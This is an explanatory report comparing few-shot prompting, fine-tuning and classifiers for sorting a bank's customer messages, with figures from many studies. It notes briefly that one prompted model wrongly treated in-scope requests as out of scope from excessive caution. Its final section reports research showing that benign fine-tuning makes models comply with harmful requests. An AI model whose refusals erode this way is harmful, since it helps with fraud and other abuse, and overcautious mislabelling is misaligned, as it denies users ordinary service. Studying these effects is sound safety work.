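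With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% under the rule and 86.9% with the second prompt. It had solved most of the problems, but 96.5% of its solutions had no valid answer in the expected format. With 16 examples, it scored 81.1% under the rule and 84.5% with the second prompt. Qwen's accuracy fell slightly with the extra examples, but someone who used only the rule would mistake its better formatting for a large improvement in mathematics.

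An instruction describing the format had the same effect as many examples. With that instruction and one example, Qwen scored 83.3% under the rule. But following the format seems to have lowered its score with the second prompt, which fell from 86.9% to 83.4%.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar fault in a common testing program, this time one that understated zero-shot performance. The program took the last number in a response as the answer, although the prompt had asked for the answer in a box. Once the researchers corrected this, most of the recent open models they tested did at least as well with no examples as with eight, including Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers also tried seven ways of choosing the examples, which made little difference. Solutions written by stronger models made better examples than the usual ones, but they rarely beat using no examples.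 Only weaker or older models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, clearly benefited from examples.

In another test, Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the words in the examples with "XXX", and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B hardly changed. They concluded that strong models largely ignore the examples. That is hard to reconcile with Mathstral's ten-point loss, or with their own error counts for Llama-3.1-8B. Of 1,319 problems, Llama failed 91 both with and without examples, 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. As with reworded prompts, its average accuracy stayed almost the same while many individual results changed, in this case on 183 problems, or 14%.

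### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, need worked examples even less. In *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested several on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with the multiple-choice options removed. Qwen3-32B scored 56.2% with no examples, 53.7% with short solutions written by people, and 50.1% with long solutions written by a reasoning model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 44.5% with no examples to 41.2% with the short solutions and 32.7% with the long ones. Qwen3-32B's 2.5-point drop with short solutions amounts to only about five questions, but all three models compared in this way scored highest with no examples and lowest with long solutions.

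To find out why, they had another language model divide each piece of reasoning into steps and judge which steps supported or contradicted each other. With no examples, 84% of Qwen3-32B's steps branched, meaning they were connected to more than one later step, compared with only 28% with the long examples. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models copied the structure of the examples and explored fewer alternatives. This can't be the whole explanation, because the long examples contained a lot of exploration and checking but produced the least branching.

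*Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in scenarios with strange rules, also found that examples can reduce accuracy. A 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly without examples but only 88% to 98% of them with examples, depending on the rules. Under one set of rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67%, while Qwen2.5-72B remained nearly perfect. Newer models outperform all three, and it is unclear whether the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 still lose accuracy when given examples.

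### Sorting text into categories

Examples are more useful for classification, which rarely calls for long reasoning. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared zero-shot prompts with four-example prompts on five datasets. The table shows the models' accuracy when they answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | GPT-5.2, no examples | GPT-5.2, four examples | Qwen3-8B, no examples | Qwen3-8B, four examples |
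|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 87.8% | 88.6% | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Types of question (TREC-QC) | 93.0% | 93.6% | 80.2% | 77.2% |
| Positive or negative reviews (SST-2) | 94.5% | 96.0% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| Irony (SemEval-2018) | 85.4% | 86.7% | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) | 82.8% | 83.9% | 32.1% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 gained between 0.6 and 1.5 points, or between 1.0 and 3.6 when the prompt also told it to think step by step. Guo and colleagues say its relative improvement in F1, a score that counts both missed and mistaken labels, was usually 1% to 3%. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the improvement often exceeded 10%. If the gains on the news topics carried over to the bank's messages, four examples would produce about 800 more correct labels a day with GPT-5.2 and about 7,500 more with Qwen3-8B.

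On sarcasm, the examples probably helped Qwen3-8B by moving the boundary it drew between the task's two labels. Without examples it scored 32%, much worse than a coin toss, which means that the boundary was in the wrong place. The examples didn't make the model good at recognising sarcasm, since its score with them, 44%, was still worse than a coin toss.

Examples lowered accuracy only once, when Qwen3-8B sorted questions by the type of answer they called for. Guo and colleagues suspect that the model followed the examples too closely. The task has six labels, so four examples left at least two labels without any, and majority label bias may have pulled answers away from these. When the model reasoned before answering, the examples raised its accuracy on the same task by eight points. If the bank used only four examples, at least eight of its twelve categories would have none.

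### How many examples are enough?

In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested how well seven models classified sentences from software specifications as the number of examples in the prompt rose from 0 to 160. One task was to separate sentences about what the software should do from sentences about a quality it should have, such as speed. Another task had 12 categories.

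The researchers compared three ways of picking the examples for each sentence. The first picked them at random. The second picked sentences with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The third picked sentences with similar TF-IDF weights, which are higher for words that occur often in a sentence but rarely in the rest of the collection. TF-IDF worked best for every model except the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers also drew candidates from each category in turn to avoid leaving out rare categories.

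| Model | Two categories (PURE dataset) | Twelve categories (PROMISE dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Peaked at about 5 to 20 examples, then slowly declined | No significant drop |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Peaked at about 5 to 20 examples, then slowly declined | No significant drop |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Peaked at about 5 to 20 examples, then slowly declined | Declined sharply |
| Gemma-3-4B | Peaked at about 5 to 20 examples, then slowly declined | Declined sharply |
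| DeepSeek-V3 | Levelled off | Improved between 120 and 160 examples |
| Mistral-7B | Kept improving | Remained steady overall, but got worse on rare categories after a peak |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Declined from the start | Declined sharply, especially beyond 80 examples |

Tang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how well each model handles long prompts. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, began to assign several categories to one sentence. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the number of examples from their relevance, because the closest matches come first and the hundredth example resembles the sentence less than the fifth does.

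Evidence on prompts with hundreds of examples is mixed. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues found that models built for long prompts kept improving with hundreds of examples on tasks with many labels, and that the order of the examples mattered much less at that scale. But *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites two other 2024 studies in which the largest number of examples did not always give the best result. The bank has little reason to fill the prompt with examples just because the model accepts a long one.

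### The character between the examples

The developer also has to mark where one example ends and the next begins. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators, including commas, hash signs and new lines, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the accuracy gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a gap of nearly 46 points. On Banking77, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a new line separated the examples.

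The gap between GPT-4o's best and worst scores depends on just two of the 30 characters tested as separators between examples. Its average across all 30 was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. It is also unlikely that GPT-4o lost more than half of its knowledge when question marks separated the examples. The researchers used a standard automatic scoring program, so rigid scoring of the kind that Hua and colleagues criticized may explain some of the drop.

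Scoring probably doesn't explain everything, though. In a task where Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list, separating the examples with a new line instead of a space raised the model's attention to the correct entry by 25%. This suggests the separator affects how well the model finds the relevant part of the prompt. The larger model was not more robust on a test of common sense, where the gap was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter version.

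Su and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a line to the prompt that named the character separating the examples. Accuracy, averaged over all the separators, rose by 1.5 to 27.9 points, depending on the model and the test. A new line and an exclamation mark were the best separators overall. Fine-tuning the model on randomly varied separators did not help.

### Choosing for a particular application

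Models that are worse at following instructions need examples more. Base models need them most, because they can continue text but have had no training in following instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, found that the quality and length of the examples could substantially change base models' scores on reasoning tests. Longer worked solutions generally helped on a set of competition problems. For harder problems, the developers switched to zero-shot prompts, because examples can limit how long a model reasons.

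Examples may also hurt when they leave out the reasoning a task requires. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three examples lowered scores in mathematics and science but raised most models' scores in question answering and summarizing. The examples gave only final answers, and the researchers suspect that this discouraged the models from working through the mathematics and science problems. In summarizing, the finished text is all the model has to produce, so an example that shows only that text leaves nothing out.

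Examples also help more when the labels are unfamiliar to the model. Tang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o did badly on the 12 categories because those categories followed an outdated industry standard. When they relabelled the data to match the current standard, every model needed fewer examples to reach its best results. The new version had only nine categories, which may have made the task easier, but the result fits the idea that examples help most when they correct or extend what a model learned in training.

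The bank may therefore need different prompts for different parts of its assistant. The prompt for sorting messages has good reason to include examples, because the bank uses its own labels and draws unusual boundaries between them. Leaving aside cost and any effect on refusals, the bank could start with one or two examples per label, separate them with new lines, and have the software pick the examples closest to each message. When checking whether a customer paid the correct fee, a capable model will probably do better with the bank's rules, a clear description of the answer format and no worked examples.

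## When is a fine-tuned model more reliable than a prompted one?

If the bank's staff have already sorted thousands of messages by hand, the bank can train a model on them instead of putting a few in a prompt. The trained model will usually sort messages more accurately as long as the categories stay the same, especially if staff apply them in ways that can't be guessed from the category names. It has more trouble when the categories change or when customers ask for things the training messages didn't cover.

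A "fine-tuned model" can be either a classifier or a generative model. To make a classifier, the developer replaces the last layer of a small language model with one that has a single output for each category. The classifier can sort messages but cannot write a reply. A generative model, such as Llama or GPT-4o, still answers in text after the developer has trained it further, often with LoRA.

### A classifier against a prompted model

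Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared a classifier with a prompted model at intent detection (working out what a user wants done) on two public datasets. ATIS contains requests to a flight-information system, with 4,978 for training and 893 for testing. It has 26 labels, but about 71% of the test requests are labelled "flight". CLINC150, built by Larson and colleagues, covers 150 intents and has 15,250 training requests and 5,500 test requests, 1,000 of them out of scope.

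Their classifier was RoBERTa, a small model from 2019. The prompted model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which received the list of labels and a required output format but no examples. They also tried two simpler methods, a classifier that uses only TF-IDF word weights and a method that gives each request the label of the training requests with the most similar embeddings.

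| System | Flight requests (ATIS) | 150 purposes and out-of-scope requests (CLINC150) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 95.9% | 89.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Word-weight classifier | 95.2% | 80.9% |
| Most similar requests, full training set | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| Most similar request, five examples per label | 28.1% | 64.2% |

On the flight requests, RoBERTa won by 11.8 points. Part of the gap comes from requests with odd compound labels, such as "flight+airfare", for which Claude often gave a sensible combination that was not the official one. The word-weight classifier did almost as well as RoBERTa, so the task seems to depend more on knowing how the dataset uses its labels than on understanding language deeply. Rodrigues and Vas expect examples in the prompt to narrow the gap, but they did not test this.

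On CLINC150, the difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. But the two models reached the same overall score in different ways:

| System | In-scope requests labelled correctly | Out-of-scope requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 89.2% | 85.6% |
| Word-weight classifier | 90.7% | 36.4% |

RoBERTa's 58.1% is about what Larson and colleagues got from BERT with 250 out-of-scope training examples. A few hundred examples cannot represent every request customers might make for something the application does not offer.

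The models tie only because 18% of the test requests are out of scope. If *s* is the share of out-of-scope requests, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *s*) × in-scope accuracy + *s* × share of out-of-scope requests recognised

With these figures, RoBERTa is more accurate overall when *s* is below about 20%, and Claude is more accurate when it is above. If 5% of the bank's 100,000 daily requests were out of scope, RoBERTa would handle 94.1% of all requests correctly and Claude 89.0%. RoBERTa would miss about 2,100 of the 5,000 out-of-scope requests and mislabel about 3,800 ordinary ones, while Claude would miss about 720 and mislabel about 10,300.

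Some of Claude's mistakes on in-scope requests come from excessive caution. The reported F1 scores imply that Claude wrongly treated about 3.5% of these requests as out of scope, compared with about 0.2% for RoBERTa. The choice between them therefore depends on which kind of error costs the bank more.

### Why the classifier scored zero on new labels

Rodrigues and Vas then divided the 150 purposes into two sets of 75 to represent two applications, A and B. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on A only, and it scored 96.8% on A and exactly 0% on B. Claude, which received the relevant list of labels each time, scored 94.3% on A and 93.9% on B.

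The zero follows from the way a classifier produces its answer. RoBERTa turns a message into a list of 768 numbers, *h*. For each label *k*, the output layer has its own list of 768 weights, *w*ₖ, and a constant, *b*ₖ. It calculates

score of label *k* = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A formula called softmax converts the 75 scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and the most probable label is the answer. The layer has no weights for the labels of application B, so no message can produce one of them, however well RoBERTa represents what the message means. Because the probabilities of the old labels still add up to 100%, the wrong answer can also look confident.

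Few companies replace all their labels at once. Suppose the bank adds a category for a new savings product, and 2% of its 100,000 daily messages belong there. An unchanged classifier would mislabel all 2,000 of those messages but sort the rest as before. To fix this, the bank would have to add an output to the last layer and retrain the model, whereas with a prompted model it would only have to add a line to the instructions.

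This problem comes from the fixed output layer, not from fine-tuning in general. A fine-tuned generative model writes its answer token by token, so it can in principle produce a label that was not in its training data. Rodrigues and Vas did not test how reliably it does this.

### Speech, speed and price

Rodrigues and Vas also list noisy speech among the prompted model's strengths. They turned 120 requests into synthetic speech, added white noise and transcribed the result with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. With no added noise, Claude labelled 98.3% of the transcripts correctly and the word-weight classifier 92.5%. When the noise was as strong as the speech, Whisper got about 29% of the words wrong, and Claude's score fell to 92.5% and the classifier's to 80.0%. This is evidence that Claude handles transcription errors better than a method based on individual words. The test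 did not include RoBERTa, so it does not show whether Claude also handles them better than a fine-tuned language model.

The classifiers were much faster:

| System | Median time per request | Time exceeded by the slowest 5% | Price per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weight classifier | Under 0.1 ms | Under 0.1 ms | $0.00 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 2.4 ms | Not reported | $0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 981 ms | 1,787 ms | $0.25 |

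The zeros don't include the cost of the computer that runs the classifier or of the people who label its training data. Claude would cost the bank $25 a day, so the delay may matter more than the fee. One second is a long pause in a phone conversation, though a customer using a chat window might not notice it.

### Labels that mean more than their names

A prompted model has only the label's name and whatever definition the developer writes. A fine-tuned model also learns from thousands of examples that people labeled. This is a large advantage when people use a label in a way that its name doesn't suggest.

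In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) compared the two approaches on descriptions of attacks from the Global Terrorism Database. The task was to assign each attack to one or more of nine categories, such as bombing or kidnapping. The table gives the results on 2,000 incidents from 2017 or later.

| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Fine-tuned classifier, built on texts about armed conflict | 79.70% |
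| Confli-mBERT | Fine-tuned classifier, built on general texts | 75.80% |
| ConflLlama (8 billion parameters) | Fine-tuned generative model | 72.85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt | 65.85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompt | 60.95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prompt | 56.45% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | Prompt | 51.90% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Prompt | 31.25% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | Prompt | 31.10% |

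For bombings, Gemini almost matched the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.95 against 0.96. The words "bomb" and "explosion" make those reports easy to recognise. For the category "Unknown", the three commercial models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while ConfliBERT scored 0.65. Human coders chose "Unknown" when nothing else fitted, and a model can hardly infer from the name which reports they put there. The bank would have the same difficulty with a category called "other enquiry".

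Meher gave the prompted models no examples and did not ask them to reason first, and acknowledges that doing either would probably have helped. Confli-mBERT had been trained on 170,623 labelled incidents. The results show how well a model can classify incidents from the category names alone, but not how well it would do with a carefully written few-shot prompt.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) covered many more tasks and used fuller prompts, with the label definitions from 24 published papers. It replaced each paper's own model with Jev, a commercial "typed decision model" that takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. Jev did about as well as the original model or better on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original had been trained on the paper's labelled data. Šuppa and Kopčan chose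 many of the papers because they expected them to be hard for Jev, so those fractions would probably be higher for an ordinary mix of tasks.

When Jev did worse, the most common cause the researchers identified was an unstated labeling convention. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, even without a call to violence. Annotators gave this label to 150 test posts, but Jev gave it to only 85. Adding sentences that spelled out such conventions raised scores by 2.5 points on average. An automatic search for better questions raised them by 14.4 points, so missing conventions seem to be only part of the problem.

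Other comparisons fit this pattern. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned classifier at recognising positive and negative sentiment, a task that needs little explanation. Most of them did worse than fine-tuned classifiers at assigning genres and topics, which annotators had labelled using specific guidelines. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuned classifiers beat every zero-shot setup at sorting Reddit users' responses to misinformation, with most of their advantage on responses expressing belief. But in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the leading zero-shot systems were on average no more than about two points behind models fine-tuned on the same kind of data, although they were far ahead on some datasets and far behind on others.

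### How many labelled messages are enough?

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how many labelled examples a model needs to outperform Jev, which needs none. They trained DeBERTa, a classifier similar to RoBERTa, and Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative model. For Qwen they used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights less precisely.

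| Task | Number of labels | Examples DeBERTa needed | Examples Qwen3.5-4B needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 3 | 100 to 250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 3 | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer |
| Types of question (TREC-6) | 6 | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 64 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Requests in CLINC150 | 150 | No clear lead even with 14,939 | 500 to 2,500, by a very small margin |

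The models chose from at most 22 options, always including the right one, so the requests were easier to label than they would be with all 150 purposes listed. Even so, the two kinds of fine-tuning gave very different results when there were few examples per label. With 2,500 examples from CLINC150, DeBERTa scored 17.2 points below Jev, while Qwen scored 0.4 points above it. A classifier's new output layer starts with random weights and doesn't use the labels' names, so it has to learn each category entirely from examples. A generative model can use the names because it has already learned roughly what "lost card" means.

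Šuppa and Kopčan also found that generative models learn more from limited data. With 500 training examples, plus others for choosing between versions, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA closed a median of 97% of the gap between Jev's zero-shot score and that of the original paper's method. Fine-tuned classifiers closed 59%. Jev closed 72% when the researchers used the same examples to improve its questions and adjust its probabilities. That took 11 minutes and cost $1.66 per task, while the LoRA training took about an hour on a high-end graphics processor.

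### What a generative model gains from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually helps weaker models more. *LLMCARE* tested whether language models could detect cognitive impairment from transcripts of people's speech. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 68.5 to 81.1, that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 72.9 to 80.4, and that of GPT-4o, the best model without fine-tuning, only from 73.1 to 75.3. The smallest of the three models therefore scored highest after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse, as it did for a Qwen model that took both sound and text, whose score fell from 67.3 to 49.3.

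In Meher's comparison, too, the fine-tuned Llama scored 72.85%, while an untuned Llama of the same size scored 31.25%. But both classifiers did better than the fine-tuned Llama, though they had fewer than 200 million parameters. The bank therefore gains little from using a larger generative model unless labelled examples are scarce or the application also needs written answers.

*Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* compared zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and fine-tuning for labelling claims about climate change in US Congress speeches. Few-shot prompts did worse than zero-shot prompts. Fine-tuning on the same examples gave substantially better results, so the examples contained useful information that the models failed to use when given them in a prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a large model, performed best overall with a zero-shot prompt, but it cost about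 ten times as much as the fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to produce the format that a program expects. *PVminerLLM* tested how well models extract codes, more detailed sub-codes and the relevant passages from messages written by patients. Adding one example to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's F1 score for the main codes from 19.9 to 30.8. But with zero, one or two examples, even the largest model missed many items, partly because it struggled to produce complete output in the required structure. The researchers took this as a reason to fine-tune.

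Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a valid format, though. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had models decide how to distribute decoys in a computer network when a machine leaves. Fine-tuning with LoRA improved all six open models, and the modest-sized fine-tuned models beat every prompted model, including four commercial ones. Every prompted model did worse than giving all possible placements the same probability. After fine-tuning, invalid output limited the results more than poor predictions did. The bank's software would therefore still have to check each label against the permitted list.

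### Outside the training data

Fine-tuning may improve a model on data similar to its training set but make it worse at the same task on other data. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) fine-tuned models to grade answers from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque, using training data drawn from 100,000 examples generated with GPT models. They tested the models on RECON, which had a similar origin, and on FLASK, which had scores from human graders. The table shows how closely the grades from Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, correlated with the correct ones.

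| Latxa model and language | RECON, before fine-tuning | RECON, after | FLASK, before fine-tuning | FLASK, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, English | 0.526 | 0.841 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| 8 billion parameters, Spanish | 0.501 | 0.723 | 0.193 | 0.258 |
| 8 billion parameters, Basque | 0.460 | 0.735 | 0.213 | 0.308 |
| 70 billion parameters, English | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.594 | 0.440 |
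| 70 billion parameters, Spanish | 0.705 | 0.856 | 0.476 | 0.350 |
| 70 billion parameters, Basque | 0.750 | 0.831 | 0.424 | 0.336 |

(Another of their tables gives somewhat different figures for the larger model, but the changes go in the same direction.)

The small model improved on both test sets, but on FLASK it still scored below the untuned large model. The large model improved only on RECON, and it gave the top grade of 5 more often with each pass through the training data. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the knowledge to do the task without training, while the large one could already do it and became overconfident. The large model may also have learned what a GPT-written answer of each quality looks like, which would help on RECON but not with human graders.

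On FLASK, the large model got slightly better at grading conciseness and readability but worse at grading logic and factual accuracy. Its harmlessness grades moved further from human grades too. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals to write harmful answers, which is a separate problem from judging such answers poorly.

A bank that tests its fine-tuned model only on messages set aside from the training data would see only the kind of result in the RECON columns, which show an improvement in every row.

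### Does a model generalise better from its prompt or from its weights?

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in its prompt and through fine-tuning. The researchers invented the facts so that they could not have appeared in the model's earlier training. One dataset described fictional celebrities in only one order, such as name first and description second. The questions gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model answered almost perfectly. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got almost none right because it chose names that had been the answers in training.

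Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller in a more realistic dataset of about 2,200 short articles on related topics, and neither method did well when the training data contained only one fact about a category. Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a language model write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions from the training data in its prompt, then adding these to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set did about as well as putting the facts in the prompt, and in many cases better.

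In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they taught 18 open models artificial languages, either by fine-tuning or by putting examples in the prompt. Each language consisted of strings of symbols that follow a hidden grammar, and the models learned from up to 1,024 examples. The test was whether a model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the same language. The two methods did equally well on strings from a different language, and both succeeded only if that language was close to the original.

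Ghosh and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of earlier comparisons to unequal conditions, such as different numbers of examples or too little training. Their results also conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, but different tasks probably explain that conflict, since both studies gave the two methods the same information. Models draw new conclusions from a stated fact more easily when the fact is in the prompt, while repeated training is a good way to learn a pattern from many examples. Sorting messages depends mostly on patterns, but answering a customer's question can depend on a fact, such as "Premium customers pay no fee abroad". A customer may well ask "Which account has no foreign fees?", which requires the model to use that fact in reverse.

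### Sending uncertain requests to a larger model

An application can also combine the two methods by having a classifier answer the easy requests and pass the rest to a prompted model. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) ran a small classifier called SetFit several times on each request while randomly switching off parts of the network. If the predictions varied a lot, they treated the classifier as uncertain and sent the request to a large model. According to Rodrigues and Vas, this kept most of the large model's accuracy with half the delay.

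*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) adds a way to shorten the large model's prompt. Five copies of BERT first labelled each message, and disagreement between them was the measure of uncertainty. For uncertain messages, the prompt listed only the labels BERT scored as most likely. This removed about 80% of the labels on one dataset and 50% on another. The shortened list contained the right label slightly more than 90% of the time, and in the remaining cases the large model could not choose it.

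A simpler method uses the model's own probability. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a program that accepts an answer only if its probability reaches a set threshold and otherwise asks a stronger model or a person. The paper cites a study in which such a program kept nearly all of a stronger judge's accuracy at a little over half the price.

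All these methods depend on the first model being uncertain when it is wrong. A classifier that confidently labels a tax question "fees" will not pass it on. Rodrigues and Vas recommend a hybrid for noisy speech, but they did not measure how many of the out-of-scope requests RoBERTa missed would have been caught by a confidence threshold. The bank would have to measure this on its own messages.

### The bank's assistant

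Suppose first that the bank's twelve categories have not changed for years and staff have labelled several thousand messages. A fine-tuned classifier is then the better choice for sorting. It would learn what staff mean by "other enquiry" and add almost no delay. The bank can also run it on its own computers, so the end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service would not affect it. Its main weakness would be out-of-scope requests, so the bank could add a prompted check on messages the classifier is unsure about.

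The mix of messages can change even if the categories do not. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after a service outage. They simulated such changes by resampling their test data. For both DeBERTa and Jev, a confidence threshold chosen before a moderate change still worked almost as well afterwards. More extreme changes did more damage to the models' confidence estimates. The simulation changed only how often each kind of message appeared, while a real outage would also change what customers write.

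If the bank adds or redefines categories every month, a prompted model is the safer choice. The bank can add the new definition to the prompt, along with any convention staff follow and an example or two, and use it the same day. It should still rerun its tests on the old categories, because editing the prompt can change answers unrelated to the edit.

A new category that receives 1% of messages would receive 1,000 a day, which would give the bank enough training data, but staff would have to label it. If the bank splits "card problem" into "lost card" and "declined card", staff also have to relabel the old messages before training on them. With a few hundred labelled messages, a generative model fine-tuned with LoRA is likely to learn the new categories better than a classifier would, but the bank would have to repeat the labelling and training every time the categories changed.

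A bank's fees and account rules belong in the prompt whether or not the model is fine-tuned. When the overdraft fee changes, the bank can correct one line, whereas a model that learned the old fee in training may keep quoting it.

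## Does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning often makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. The size of this effect depends heavily on the kind of data. Training on general instructions usually weakens refusals, while training on narrower tasks such as mathematics problems usually doesn't.

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo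 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%. The system prompt was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the rise.

Fraud and deception, the category a bank would worry about most, was consistently among the categories where harm increased most. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have lost some of their safety training, or that training them to be helpful might have conflicted with it, but did not test which explanation was right.

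### 138 fine-tuned models

Three years later, Cao, Lyu and colleagues published a much larger experiment in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain instructions, with Code-Alpaca focused on programming. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

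Each of the eight models was trained with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each dataset separately, three times with different random seeds, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. A seed determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. Two of the eight models were also fully fine-tuned on the three instruction datasets, which produced another 18.

The researchers sent every model the same 288 harmful requests before and after training. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether each answer gave the help asked for, and counted partial help as compliance. A second judge model from a different company agreed with it on 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers, though no person checked the labels.

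Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 models. The table gives the results for LoRA, including the lowest and highest figures from the repeated runs.

| Model | Before training | After instructions (three datasets) | After GSM8K | After MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0% to 59.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3% to 33.7% | 2.8% to 3.5% | 1.4% to 3.8% |
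| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2% to 91.7% | 21.9% to 25.0% | 22.6% to 28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7% to 23.6% | 4.5% to 5.9% | 1.7% to 4.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 6.9% to 47.6% | 24.3% to 35.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10.1% to 35.8% | 0.7% to 1.7% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1% to 21.9% | 1.0% to 2.1% | 0.3% to 2.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2% to 21.9% | 0.3% to 1.0% | 0.3% to 0.7% |

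Among models fine-tuned with LoRA, 63 of the 72 trained on instructions passed the 10-point mark, compared with 3 of the 48 trained on mathematics or medicine. All three were OLMo-2-13B models trained on GSM8K, and a developer would have had no reason to expect this from its word problems. A plausible reason for the general pattern is that instruction datasets show the model complying with one request after another, in the same conversational form that harmful requests take, and almost never refusing.

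Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. On the same three datasets, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance to between 53.5% and 84.4%, and Qwen3-8B's to between 40.6% and 70.8%. However, the LoRA runs changed only the attention layers and used a different learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

The results also depended on the random seed. After training on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3-14B complied with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of the harmful requests in three runs that differed only in the seed. That gap between the highest and lowest rates was the widest among the LoRA models, and the median gap was 5 points. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, only some seeds passed the 10-point mark.

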